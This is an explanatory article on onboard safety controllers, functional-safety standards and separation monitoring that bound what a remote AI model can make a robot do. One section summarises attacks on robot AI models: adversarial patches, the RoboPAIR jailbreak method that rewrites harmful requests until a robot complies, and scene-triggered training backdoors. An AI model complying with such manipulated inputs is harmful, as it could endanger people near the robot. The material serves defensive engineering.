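# Onboard safety layers that limit what a remote AI model can make a robot do

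## What is an onboard safety layer, and what is it meant to stop?

An onboard safety layer is the hardware and software on a robot that can block, reduce or stop a movement commanded by another part of the system. Factory robots had such layers long before AI models drove them, mainly to protect people from programming errors and broken parts. Many robots now receive goals, plans or motion commands from a remote model, meaning an AI model that runs on servers away from the robot. One hosted model can drive many robots, so a bad version can send bad commands to all of them within the same minute, and how each robot responds depends on its onboard equipment.

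The arithmetic here uses an invented fleet of 1,000 identical wheeled robots, each with one arm, all run by one hosted model. Each robot works 4,000 hours a year, so the fleet works 4 million robot-hours a year. Each arm has 20 kg of moving mass and carries 5 kg. The arm and base both brake at 4 m/s².

### From a request to a motor

Suppose a worker asks one of these robots to fetch a crate. A reasoning model on the server first breaks the request into steps. At this stage each command is still a goal, such as "drive to shelf 12". *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a current Google model of this kind, which developers reach over the internet and which plans a task before handing the movements to other software. In a demonstration, the model called the navigation and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to make the robot fetch a snack.

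A vision-language-action model (VLA) then turns camera images and the instruction into robot movements. It may run on the server, on the robot, or partly on each. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) described a model split between a large part in the cloud, which answered in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer. It took about 250 milliseconds in total to get from camera image to movement command. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 25 cm in that time, so every command is based on a slightly outdated view of the scene.

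The VLA outputs a short series of targets. According to *Physical AI*, a survey of robots run by learned models (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), these can be positions, speeds or torques, and the choice determines how much work is left to the lower-level control systems. With a position target, the robot controller works out the joint angles and corrects errors during the movement. With a torque target, the model has to do much more of the stabilising itself. The final stage is the drives, the power electronics that regulate the current in each motor.

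A safety layer can act at more than one point on this path. Before a command reaches the robot controller, software can refuse it if its target is out of bounds or it arrives too late. Gao and colleagues describe giving every batch of movements an expiry time, after which the robot withholds the batch unless it passes a new check. Software at the same point can also limit a command by capping its speed or substituting the nearest permitted movement.

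The safety controller, which sits closer to the motors, is a separate, redundant computer that checks the robot against fixed limits and can stop it. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, lists limits on joint position, joint speed, tool speed, force and momentum, along with up to eight planes that bound the workspace.

Other safeguards operate at a higher level and depend on AI models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes guardrails in which a language model translates written safety rules into formal logic, in a loop that runs about once a second. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels about a metre between checks. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google's reasoning model can detect people nearby and stop the robot when someone comes too close, but this stop depends on the same model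 whose failure is the concern. In the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the company recommends combining reasoning models that judge whether a task is safe with low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force, and with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

### Four ways a remote model goes bad

A faulty update is the most ordinary case. The model itself may be at fault, since further training can erode skills that an earlier version had, or the model may not match the robot. Gao and colleagues give the example of a tool whose coordinate frame sits at 90 degrees to that of the robot's base, so an instruction to move a little along "x" sends the gripper in a different direction depending on which frame is used. A new version trained on the other convention could send sensible numbers and still produce the wrong motion on all 1,000 robots.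 The survey therefore calls for a compatibility check on each robot before a new version goes live, and adds that a rollback has to restore the matching configuration as well as the old model weights.

A model can also fail because the scene is unfamiliar, even if nothing on the server has changed. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated benchmark in which changes to the camera viewpoint cut one VLA's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. A failed task doesn't necessarily involve a dangerous movement, and newer models have replaced the one in that test. However, Google DeepMind's model card of July 2026 still lists limited generalisation to tasks unlike the training data as a known limitation.

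An attacker may instead manipulate the model through its inputs. A small printed patch in the camera's view can disrupt a VLA's actions, and in simulation such patches have reduced task success by up to 100%. Gao and colleagues describe RoboPAIR, a method that rewrites harmful requests until a language-model-controlled robot complies. It often reached a 100% success rate, and one of its three targets was a commercial four-legged robot that the attackers could only query from outside. These figures are not comparable, because making a robot miss a cup takes less control than steering its arm towards a chosen point. Backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger in the scene, come closer to steering. One such attack produced the attacker's chosen sequence of actions in 58.4% of attempts on average.

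The remaining case is an intruder on the server or in the update service. The robot then receives commands over the right connection, with valid signatures. Authentication confirms who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but as Gao and colleagues point out, a compromised component with valid credentials can still send false information. Unlike an accidental fault, an intruder may also deliberately target the safety layer itself.

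Suppose the tool-speed limit is 1 m/s and the measured speed is 1.4 m/s. The cause may be a bad update, odd lighting, a sticker on a crate or a stolen password, but the safety layer stops the robot in every case because it only compares the two speeds. Gao and colleagues note that safety filters limit unsafe physical actions "without identifying the underlying attack". This is an advantage because there is no time to diagnose the cause while the arm is moving, and a model with a backdoor can behave normally in every test that lacks the trigger. However, a layer that checks only force and speed can't stop a robot from carrying a cup to a destination that an attacker picked if the robot stays within those limits.

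### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The central standard for machinery is ISO 13849-1. Its basic unit is the safety function, a specified protective task with a stated reliability. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets out what a designer has to write down for each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the reaction, the safe state the reaction must reach, the permitted response time, the machine's behaviour when power fails, and the conditions for a restart.

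For the example robot, one safety function could be to hold tool speed below 1 m/s. Its trigger is a measured speed above 1 m/s, its reaction is braking, and its safe state is standstill. Braking alone takes 0.25 seconds from 1 m/s at 4 m/s², so no design could meet a permitted response time of 0.2 seconds. The function covers the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the part that cuts the power, so a working computer cannot fulfil it if the sensor is broken.

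Another standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts power at once. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint then brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its planned path. Cutting power does not halt a joint by itself: Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that inertia keeps it turning, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment.
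- Category 1 brakes under control and then cuts power. The arm stays on its path while it slows down. Universal Robots uses this for the red emergency button.
- Category 2 brakes under control and keeps the power on, while the safety controller monitors the standstill. A light curtain or a laser scanner typically triggers it when a person steps in.

Stopping all movement works well for an arm on a stable base but less well for some other machines. For example, heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a walking robot that keeps its motors powered during a category 1 stop until it can halt without falling.

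Redundancy lets a safety function survive a broken part. Universal Robots describes an arrangement in which two independent channels monitor each other, so a single fault cannot lead to loss of the function. This arrangement protects less well against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both channels, such as heat that damages two identical circuits. ISO 13849-1 therefore has a separate requirement to avoid such failures.

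The standard then grades each safety function with a Performance Level (PL) from a to e, based on its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the function from working when triggered. The table multiplies the rates from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* by the example fleet's 4 million robot-hours.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the example fleet, for one safety function |
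|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 12 to 40 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 to 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 to 0.4 |

Universal Robots reports that the testing body TÜV Rheinland has certified all its safety functions to Performance Level d (PL d), which means between one dangerous failure per ten million hours of operation and one per million. A fleet that runs a total of four million hours a year would therefore have between one failure every two and a half years and four a year. A failure can hurt someone only if the same robot also exceeds its limit while the function is out of order.

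A bad model update could make many robots exceed a limit at once, including some whose safety function has already failed. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, and on the pessimistic assumption that no failure is detected for a year, about 4 in 1,000 robots would have lost the function after 4,000 hours of operation. If the update then drove all 1,000 arms too fast, about 996 would still stop. Two channels that monitor each other should find most faults well within a year.

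The calculation applies only to failures that occur independently in each robot. A mistake in the specification, such as the same wrong speed limit stored in all 1,000 robots, is a systematic failure, which the hourly rate does not measure. ISO 13849-1 addresses such failures through planning, review and testing. The rate also excludes attacks. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security, although the newer robot standard ISO 10218-1:2025 requires a security assessment. DGUV also notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, so it contains no method written specifically for determining the Performance Level of a stop triggered by a VLA.

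### Three tests of independence

A safety layer is model-independent if it works the same way whatever the remote model outputs, and if the two share no component whose failure could affect both. Three tests can check for this on a real robot.

Separate computing means the layer runs on its own processor, with its own memory and timing. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared fault in scheduling, memory or power can disable a learned policy and its safeguard together. They add that voltage problems can reach otherwise isolated components, so a check of the layer's separation should include the power supply.

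Separate sensing means that the layer measures what it limits with sensors that the model's side cannot corrupt. If a filter and a vision-language-action model (VLA) both locate a person with the same camera, an adversarial patch or a frozen image misleads both. Limits on joint speed meet this requirement fairly easily, because a safety controller can have its own sensors in the joints. Limits that depend on where people are need extra equipment, such as a safety-rated laser scanner.

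The last test is that nothing arriving along the command path can change the safety configuration, meaning the stored limits, zones and stop settings that the safety controller enforces. According to DGUV, the standard's rules for setting safety parameters by software cover only manual changes by authorised persons, for instance with a designated tool, not automated ones. Each robot needs to be checked individually. Universal Robots lets outside programs command its arms through an interface, and separately lets users configure, and in some cases deactivate, certain safety functions within what the standards permit. These two routes must stay separate. If the server that sends the movements could also raise the speed limit from 1 m/s to 3 m/s, the safety controller would enforce 3 m/s, even if it ran on a separate computer with its own sensors.

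## How does a safety controller enforce limits on position and speed?

A safety controller uses sensors in the joints to calculate the arm's position and speed. It compares the results with its stored limits and stops the arm if it exceeds one of them. The controller repeats this cycle many times a second. It does not use cameras or the remote model's stated goal.

### From joint angles to a stop

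Each motor has a sensor that measures its angle. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for the safety software on ABB's robot arms, describes two comparisons that use these measurements. In the first, the robot's main computer sends every target position to the drives and the safety controller at the same time. The drives then report the position the motor actually reached. A moving motor always trails its target slightly, so the controller permits a small lag, but SafeMove stops the arm if the lag exceeds that limit.

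Suppose the arm's measured position may lag its target by up to 1 degree. If the target is 30 degrees and the sensor reads 29.6, the arm continues. If the sensor reads 25, either the motor has failed to follow or the sensor is wrong, and the controller stops the arm without needing to determine which.

SafeMove checks the measured position and speed against limits that an authorised user has set. If a remote model sends a command for a swing that is far too fast, this check catches it. SafeMove also compares the target with the reading, but that can't catch a bad command, because the two still agree when the drives carry it out. Two processors do the calculation in parallel.

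The *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012) from FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, describes two independent processors that check the motors' positions and speeds, compare their data with each other, and can cut motor power through two separate channels. The system also tests itself periodically so that hidden faults do not build up. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2022) describes two other ways to provide a pair of channels, using either two safety controllers outside the main processor or one integrated into it and one outside. The integrated version leaves less separation between the safety layer and the computer that handles the model's commands.

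SafeMove also has a shared path, since the measured positions travel to the safety controller through the main computer. A random fault there should show up as a mismatch between the target and measured positions. An intruder in the main computer might be able to forge matching values for both, depending on how the drives protect their messages. The Performance Level does not account for such attacks.

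The motor readings also give an angle only within a single turn, so the controller has to count whole turns. Assuming a gear ratio of 100 to 1, one motor turn moves the joint by 3.6 degrees and shifts a tool 1 m away by about 6 cm. A miscount of one turn would therefore put the tool's calculated distance from a boundary off by up to that much. To check for such errors, ABB has the arm move to a stored reference position, where the controller confirms that its calculated joint angles match. Until that check succeeds, the arm can move only in manual mode at reduced speed.

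Once the controller has the joint angles, it combines them with the stored dimensions of the arm and tool to work out the tool's position and speed. Take a flat arm with two links, each 0.5 m long. The shoulder turns at ω₁ and the elbow at ω₂, both at 1 radian per second (57 degrees per second) in the same direction. The forearm then turns at ω₁ + ω₂, or 2 radians per second. With the arm fully stretched, the tool speed is:

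v = 0.5 × ω₁ + 0.5 × (ω₁ + ω₂) = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 m/s

When the forearm is folded back along the upper arm, the two terms partly cancel, and the tool moves at only 0.5 m/s even though the joints turn as fast as they do when the arm is stretched out. A joint-speed limit strict enough to hold the stretched arm's tool to 1 m/s would make the folded arm needlessly slow, so safety controllers limit tool speed separately.

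For most limits, SafeMove lets the user choose whether a violation triggers a category 0 stop, a category 1 stop, or only an output signal. During a category 1 stop started by the safety controller, another function monitors the braking. If the arm slows too gradually, the controller cuts the power early; otherwise it cuts the power after one second.

### The limits themselves

A joint-range limit sets the smallest and largest angle that each joint may reach. It can stop an arm even when the tool is somewhere harmless. In ABB's example, the tool is still in what looks like a safe area, but the third joint has bent outside its range.

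Tool-speed limits usually cover the elbow too. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* explains that no point between the elbow and the tool can move faster than the faster of the two, so checking both covers the whole arm. ABB's motion planner ignores elbow speed in automatic mode, so a remote model could request a modest tool speed and still trigger a stop because the elbow has to move faster to produce it.

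Virtual walls restrict where the arm can go. Universal Robots uses flat planes, while FANUC lets the user define a box by two opposite corners. SafeMove can require the arm to stay inside a zone or outside it, and it checks a stored shape around the tool. Anything outside that shape is not checked. If the arm holds a 60 cm wide crate by its middle and the stored shape covers only the gripper, almost 30 cm of crate can pass through the wall before the limit triggers. A plane can also mark the start of a slower area. On a Universal Robots arm, the change to lower limits begins 2 cm from such a plane and finishes within 2 cm of it.

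Tool-orientation limits set a permitted direction for the tool and a tolerance around it. ABB suggests them for tools that emit something, which could include a laser or a spray nozzle that must never point at a door.

A safe standstill lets a person approach while the motors stay on. SafeMove monitors the stationary joints and triggers a category 0 stop if one of them starts to move, but the person may see a slight jerk because SafeMove takes time to react. ABB warns that working beneath an unbalanced joint that gravity pulls down may require PL e, which SafeMove does not provide. It also warns that people must stay out whenever the user has relaxed the permitted lag, for example so that the arm can press on a workpiece.

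Stopping-time and stopping-distance limits differ from the other limits because they restrict how long the arm would take to stop, and how far it would travel, if it had to stop now. Universal Robots describes a continuous calculation that slows the arm whenever a stop would otherwise exceed either limit.

Manuals often use standard names for these functions. *Safety Functions and Safety Integrity*, a page from the SafeSpace product manual, lists safely-limited position, safely-limited speed and safe operating stop (the monitored standstill).

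### Why a limit needs a margin

Suppose a bad update makes the remote model command the example arm to accelerate at 10 m/s², and the arm's tool-speed limit is 1.0 m/s. The safety controller takes 20 milliseconds to detect the violation and start the brakes. In that time the arm gains another 0.2 m/s, so it reaches 1.2 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s².

The distance it covers after crossing the limit has two parts. For a limit v, commanded acceleration a, reaction time t and braking rate b, it is:

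d = (v × t + ½ × a × t²) + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b)

The arm travels 0.022 m before the brakes act and another 0.18 m during the 0.3 seconds of braking, about 0.20 m in total. The table gives the result for other limits, with everything else unchanged.

| Speed limit | Highest speed reached | Distance after crossing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 3 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 7 cm |
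| 1.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 20 cm |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 65 cm |

An integrator who wants the arm never to exceed 1.0 m/s therefore has to set the limit at 0.8 m/s. A virtual wall has to stand at least 20 cm in front of whatever it protects, because an arm that crosses it at 1.0 m/s under the same bad command stops 20 cm past it. If the reaction time were 100 milliseconds, the arm would reach 2.0 m/s and stop 65 cm past the wall. With the original reaction time, a load heavy enough to halve the braking rate would increase the stopping distance from 20 cm to 38 cm.

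ABB states that braking starts only after the arm has crossed the limit, and that the braking distance depends on the robot, its load, its position and its speed. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Monitoring Function* likewise defines a safety limit as the condition that triggers the stop, and notes that the arm's final position may differ from the limit. According to the German accident insurers at DGUV, a force limit also takes time to act, so it normally needs a speed limit alongside it.

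Universal Robots builds part of the margin into its controller. According to the company's table, the controller slows or stops the arm before it exceeds a joint limit, so users do not have to add a stopping distance to these limits. The same table gives tolerances, including 50 mm/s for tool speed and 40 mm for the position of a safety plane, so some uncertainty remains. Slowing the arm early also limits how fast it can move. For example, on the assumptions above, an arm that must always be able to stop within 10 cm can't go faster than 0.63 m/s. FANUC also accounts for stopping distance, with an optional prediction of the stopping position for its wall checks.

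A margin also helps to avoid needless stops. ABB's planning aid, SafeMove Assistant, by default holds the planned speed to 96% of the active limit, so the arm normally stays below it. ABB states that this aid is not a safety function. It also ignores corrections that enter the path at a lower level, for example through Externally Guided Motion, an ABB interface that lets an outside computer steer the arm while it moves. ABB warns that such corrections make violations more likely. SafeMove Assistant would therefore be of little help to a vision-language-action model (VLA) that sends a stream of small corrections through such an interface. The safety controller would still enforce the limit, but it would probably have to stop the arm more often.

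### How the commercial systems compare

Universal Robots, ABB and FANUC all rate their position and speed functions at PL d and Category 3. The category describes the structure of the safety system. Category 3 requires protection against single faults, which two channels provide. The system should also detect a fault by the next time the function is needed, where reasonably practicable.

| System | Limits on position | Limits on speed and stopping | Response to a violation |
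|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots | Joint range, planes, tool orientation | Joint, tool and elbow speed; stopping time and distance | Category 0 or 1 stop, then no drive power |
| ABB SafeMove | Joint range, up to 16 zones, tool orientation | Joint, tool and elbow speed; standstill | Category 0 or 1 stop, or a signal only, depending on the function and its settings |
| FANUC Dual Check Safety | Joint range, zones, tool orientation | Joint and tool speed; standstill as a speed limit of zero | Motor power off; the settings for a zone include the stop category |

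The German robot maker KUKA offers a comparable package called SafeOperation. It has up to 16 monitored spaces plus a fixed outer boundary for the whole cell. The user can define each space by either room coordinates or joint angles.

Robots of the same brand can enforce different limits. ABB includes the safety controller in every current robot controller, but most of the limits in the table require a SafeMove option. FANUC America's *FANUC Dual Check Safety (DCS)* describes two packages, one for fixed zones and another that adds speed-limited areas. Two arms that look identical can therefore respond differently to the same bad command, so an operator of 1,000 robots needs to know which options each one has.

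SafeMove's configurable limits on joint and tool speed apply in automatic mode. In manual mode, a separate function limits the tool and the elbow to 250 mm/s, or to a lower value if the user has set one. Manual mode is for a person moving the arm with a handheld control, so an arm that follows a remote model would normally be in automatic mode.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 13849-1 grades the safety functions that a machine has already been judged to need. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers which functions a robot needs. According to ABB's summary, one clause of its previous edition, from 2011, set general requirements for any safety-related control system, such as tolerating a single fault.

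According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 edition states its functional safety requirements explicitly, whereas readers of the old edition had to infer them. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), by IDEC, a manufacturer of industrial safety equipment, lists the additions to Part 2, which is now three times as long. They include a section on safety functions, a mandatory annex on the performance those functions must reach, and an advisory annex on the information that has to accompany them.

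Part 1 of the standard is for the robot's maker and covers design and construction. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation, and for the end user. For the example robot, the maker would supply a tool-speed function that works reliably at any permitted setting, and the integrator would assess the risks on site and choose a limit of 1.0 m/s. The maker can't know whether people walk past the arm, and the integrator usually can't inspect the software inside the safety controller, so each relies on the other.

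Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes by each arm's total mass, maximum force and maximum speed. Class I robots are weaker and slower, so they are less dangerous to people nearby. Class II has stricter requirements and, as IDEC notes, includes most industrial robots. The example arm, with 20 kg of moving mass and speeds above 1 m/s, would very probably be in Class II. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American standards body ANSI, the new edition specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. Besides its security requirements, the revision includes rules on contact with people that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

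ANSI notes that ISO 10218-1 does not apply to non-industrial robots, including those that provide consumer services, although their designers can use its principles. A household robot could therefore take commands from the same hosted model as a factory arm without having to meet the same standard. The standard's new edition also takes time to reach products. ABB's June 2025 manual still lists the 2011 edition among the standards that SafeMove follows.

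### What the rating covers

PL d covers random hardware failures, and Universal Robots puts the rate of dangerous ones below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each of its safety functions, near the low end of the range that PL d allows. Over the example fleet's 4 million robot-hours a year, one function would have at most 0.72 dangerous failures a year across all 1,000 robots, or about one every 17 months.

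The figure depends on finding faults before the safety function is needed. FANUC asks operators to confirm at least twice a year that the function works, by triggering the emergency stop or switching the power off and on. For the example fleet, that means at least 2,000 checks a year. Without them, a fault that the self-tests missed could remain until a bad command arrived.

The rating also depends on how the maker developed the software. The Swedish research institute RISE assessed ABB's safety functions, including their software, against ISO 13849-1 and issued a certificate. Such an assessment gives good grounds to believe that the controller will enforce a limit of 1.0 m/s if someone enters it, but can't show that the limit is right for a particular room.

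The tool dimensions stored in the safety controller can also be wrong. ABB stresses that this tool data must match the data in the robot's program. Suppose the stored data place the tool tip 1.0 m from the shoulder, and a technician fits a gripper that is 20 cm longer. When the outstretched arm turns at 1 radian per second, the controller calculates a tip speed of 1.0 m/s, but the tip actually moves at 1.2 m/s. The arm does not stop, because both processors calculate the same speed and every component works as designed.

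Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the arm's safety system also does not protect the tool attached to the arm, or monitor how the tool and its cable are working. If the example robot carries a powered gripper, the gripper needs its own safety functions.

For these reasons, the manufacturers require a physical test after setup. ABB warns that nobody can rely on an untested configuration for personal safety and that each installed robot needs its own check, because a small mechanical deviation can make its position measurements wrong. FANUC requires a new test whenever someone changes a safety parameter. An operator with 1,000 identical robots will be tempted to test one and copy its settings to the other 999. All the robots would then share any wrong limit the test missed, and a bad model update would expose the error on every robot at once.

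## How does a robot keep a safe distance from people?

Limits on position and speed do not depend on where people are. An arm that stays inside its zone at 0.9 m/s can still hit someone who steps into that zone. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The method needs sensors that detect people and a rule for the minimum safe distance.

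In Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, which developed 3D safety sensing, explains that the method is based on the assumption that a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe. Because the robot must not touch anyone while it moves, the method also suits strong, fast industrial arms.

### The protective separation distance

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance at which the robot has to start stopping:

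S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. It equals the walking speed multiplied by the reaction time plus the stopping time.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before its brakes act, or its speed multiplied by the reaction time.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or another part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor registers it.
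- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gives guidance on these inputs for the American standards institute NIST. For the example arm, we assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, an arm speed of 1.0 m/s, a stopping time of 0.25 seconds and a total of 0.3 m for the last three terms. The table compares an assumed reaction time of 0.1 seconds for a check on the robot with one of 0.6 seconds for a server that has to receive the images, find the person and send back a stop command.

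| Term | Check on the robot (0.1 s) | Check on a server (0.6 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.560 m | 1.360 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.100 m | 0.600 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.125 m | 0.125 m |
| Reach and uncertainties | 0.300 m | 0.300 m |
| Total | 1.085 m | 2.385 m |

The robot that runs its safety check onboard has to begin stopping when a person is about 1.09 m away. If the check runs on a server instead, that distance grows to about 2.39 m. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm, because the person and the arm keep moving towards each other. The area that people have to stay out of, measured as a circle around a single point, grows from 3.7 to 17.9 square metres.

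The required distance depends as much on the inputs as on the formula. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a robot speed of 0.3 m/s and a human speed of 0.8 m/s, which it justifies by the small size of the workspace. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the required distance is about 0.35 m. If the human speed were 1.6 m/s, it would be 0.53 m.

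An arm with a speed limit of 1.0 m/s can briefly reach 1.2 m/s under a bad command from the remote model, as the earlier calculation showed. Using 1.2 m/s throughout the distance calculation raises the safe distance from 1.09 m to 1.24 m. An integrator should therefore use the highest speed the safety controller allows in practice, not the speed the model normally requests.

### Why the check belongs on the robot

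The distance has to cover the slowest response, not just the typical one. With a 250-millisecond response, as in the split Gemini Robotics model, the distance would be 1.48 m. But a wireless connection can also drop out for several seconds, and no practical distance covers that. The robot would need its own timer to stop it whenever the server has not sent an all-clear within, say, 0.6 seconds. That timer would be an onboard safety function, so the operator would still need safety hardware on the robot and would have more than doubled the distance.

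A remote check is possible in principle. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 sets requirements for safety-related communication. But a server that controlled when the robot stops would be part of the safety function, and would need a Performance Level like any other part. If the same server hosted the model, one intrusion could corrupt both the model's commands and the check on them.

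The remote model can still help by planning routes away from people or by requesting extra stops, as Google's reasoning model does. This is safe as long as the model can never cancel a stop that the onboard layer has started.

### What the current standards say

Hartmann and colleagues found that Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025 incorporates the distance formulas from ISO/TS 15066. This annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. Integrators must also tell the user the stopping distances and the number of people that the calculation allows for.

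A second standard, ISO 13855, covers the placement of safeguards on machines in general. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is the speed of the approaching person, T is the total response time including braking, D_DS is the reach past the sensor, and Z covers other uncertainties. K is 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for walking. If 2.0 m/s gives a distance above 0.5 m, the designer may use 1.6 m/s instead, but the resulting distance must be at least 0.5 m.

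For a machine that moves towards the person, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a term for the machine's travel. At constant speed, this term is the speed times T, minus half the braking rate times the square of the braking time. For the example arm, that gives 0.35 − 0.125 = 0.225 m, the same as S_r and S_s together, so both standards give a distance of 1.09 m. ISO 10218-2:2025 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, although the robot standard takes precedence for industrial robots where the two differ.

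ISO (2024) describes the speeds in ISO 13855 as proven in practical experience, but the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, or people under 14. Someone running at 3 m/s would travel 1.05 m in the 0.35 seconds the example arm needs to stop, and the arm would move 0.225 m towards them. Together they would close the 1.09 m gap before the arm stopped.

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the mobility of an arm on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025), so the example robot's driving needs a separate assessment. If the base drives forward at 1.0 m/s while the arm swings forward at 1.0 m/s, the tool approaches a person at 2.0 m/s and the required distance rises to 1.31 m. A calculation that considers only the arm would give a distance 22 cm too short.

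### Fixed zones and moving ones

The simplest form of separation monitoring stops the robot whenever a person is inside a fixed zone. Because the arm could be anywhere within its reach, the zone has to extend the full separation distance beyond that reach. For an arm with a reach of 1.0 m, the zone is a circle with a radius of 2.09 m and an area of 13.7 square metres. A zone that follows the outstretched arm covers only 5.9 square metres, but the safety system then has to track both the arm and the person continuously. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes the same choice for a robot that fastens collars on aircraft fuselages, with a fenced cell as the third option.

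The robot can also slow down gradually. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the separation rule into a speed limit for the current distance. With walking speed v_h, reaction time T_r, braking rate b, current distance d, and C for all the uncertainties together, the highest safe speed towards the person is:

v_max = √(v_h² + (b × T_r)² + 2b × (d − C)) − b × T_r − v_h

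The table uses only the distance rule for the example arm. The arm's separate speed limit of 1.0 m/s still applies.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed, check on the robot | Highest speed, check on a server |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.08 m/s | Standstill |
| 1.0 m | 0.88 m/s | Standstill |
| 1.5 m | 1.51 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 2.04 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.51 m/s | 1.09 m/s |

A robot that runs its safety check locally can keep working, slowly, until a person is 46 cm away. If the check runs on a server, the robot has to stop when the person is 1.26 m away, which rules out most work at a shared table.

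*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler rule. The permitted speed is zero at the edge of an inner protective field and rises in a straight line to normal speed at the edge of an outer warning field. If these edges lie at 0.46 m and 1.09 m for the example arm, the rule permits 0.5 m/s halfway between them, only slightly less than the 0.55 m/s the full formula would permit. The paper also proposes recording where people walk in a cell and redrawing the zones to match. This can improve the layout, but the safety distance still has to protect someone who takes an unusual path.

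### What each sensor misses

A light curtain is a row of parallel light beams across an opening. It detects anyone who breaks a beam, but not someone already standing behind it. ISO 13855 lists this limitation among the points a designer has to consider, and it is one reason a robot should not restart by itself once the beams are clear.

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through one plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Mobile robots usually carry one near the floor, where it detects legs. It does not detect a person leaning over a table or a hand reaching in from above, so the term C has to allow for this. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has separate calculations for reaching over, through and under the protective field. COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021)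 notes that C depends on the sensor's position and angle as well as its type. Moving a scanner may therefore change the required distance even if its settings stay the same.

Many scanners on mobile robots also switch between stored fields as the robot changes speed. At 0.25 m/s, the example robot needs a field of only 0.59 m. If a false speed signal selected that field while the robot was driving at 1.0 m/s, braking would start half a metre too late. That signal therefore has to come from safety-rated wheel sensors, not from the software that follows the model's commands.

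3D sensors monitor a volume instead of a plane, but they detect only the surfaces that face them, so a person behind a pallet or the robot's own arm is hidden. Tracking with several flat scanners has the same weakness, so Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues extended their system to monitor which areas were hidden from it (*Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, 2012). A controller can then treat a hidden area as occupied, though the robot will stop more often.

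Proximity sensors on the arm's surface avoid most blind spots because they move with the arm, but their range is short. If such a sensor detects a hand at 20 cm and reacts within 20 milliseconds, the example arm could move at only 0.36 m/s when a person approaches at walking speed, even with no allowance for measurement errors. These sensors therefore work best as a second layer near the arm.

Radio location is another option, but a system that tracks tags cannot find a visitor who isn't wearing one. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* states more generally that the way a device works often rules it out as a safety component, although technical progress can change this.

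Most of these sensors also react to objects that are not people, so one robot driving past another could trigger a stop. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* examines systems that tell people from machines, so that the robot slows down only where it needs to. This would avoid many stops, but it would add the danger of mistaking a person for a machine, which a plain scanner cannot do because it stops for everything.

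### Why cameras with neural networks are hard to certify

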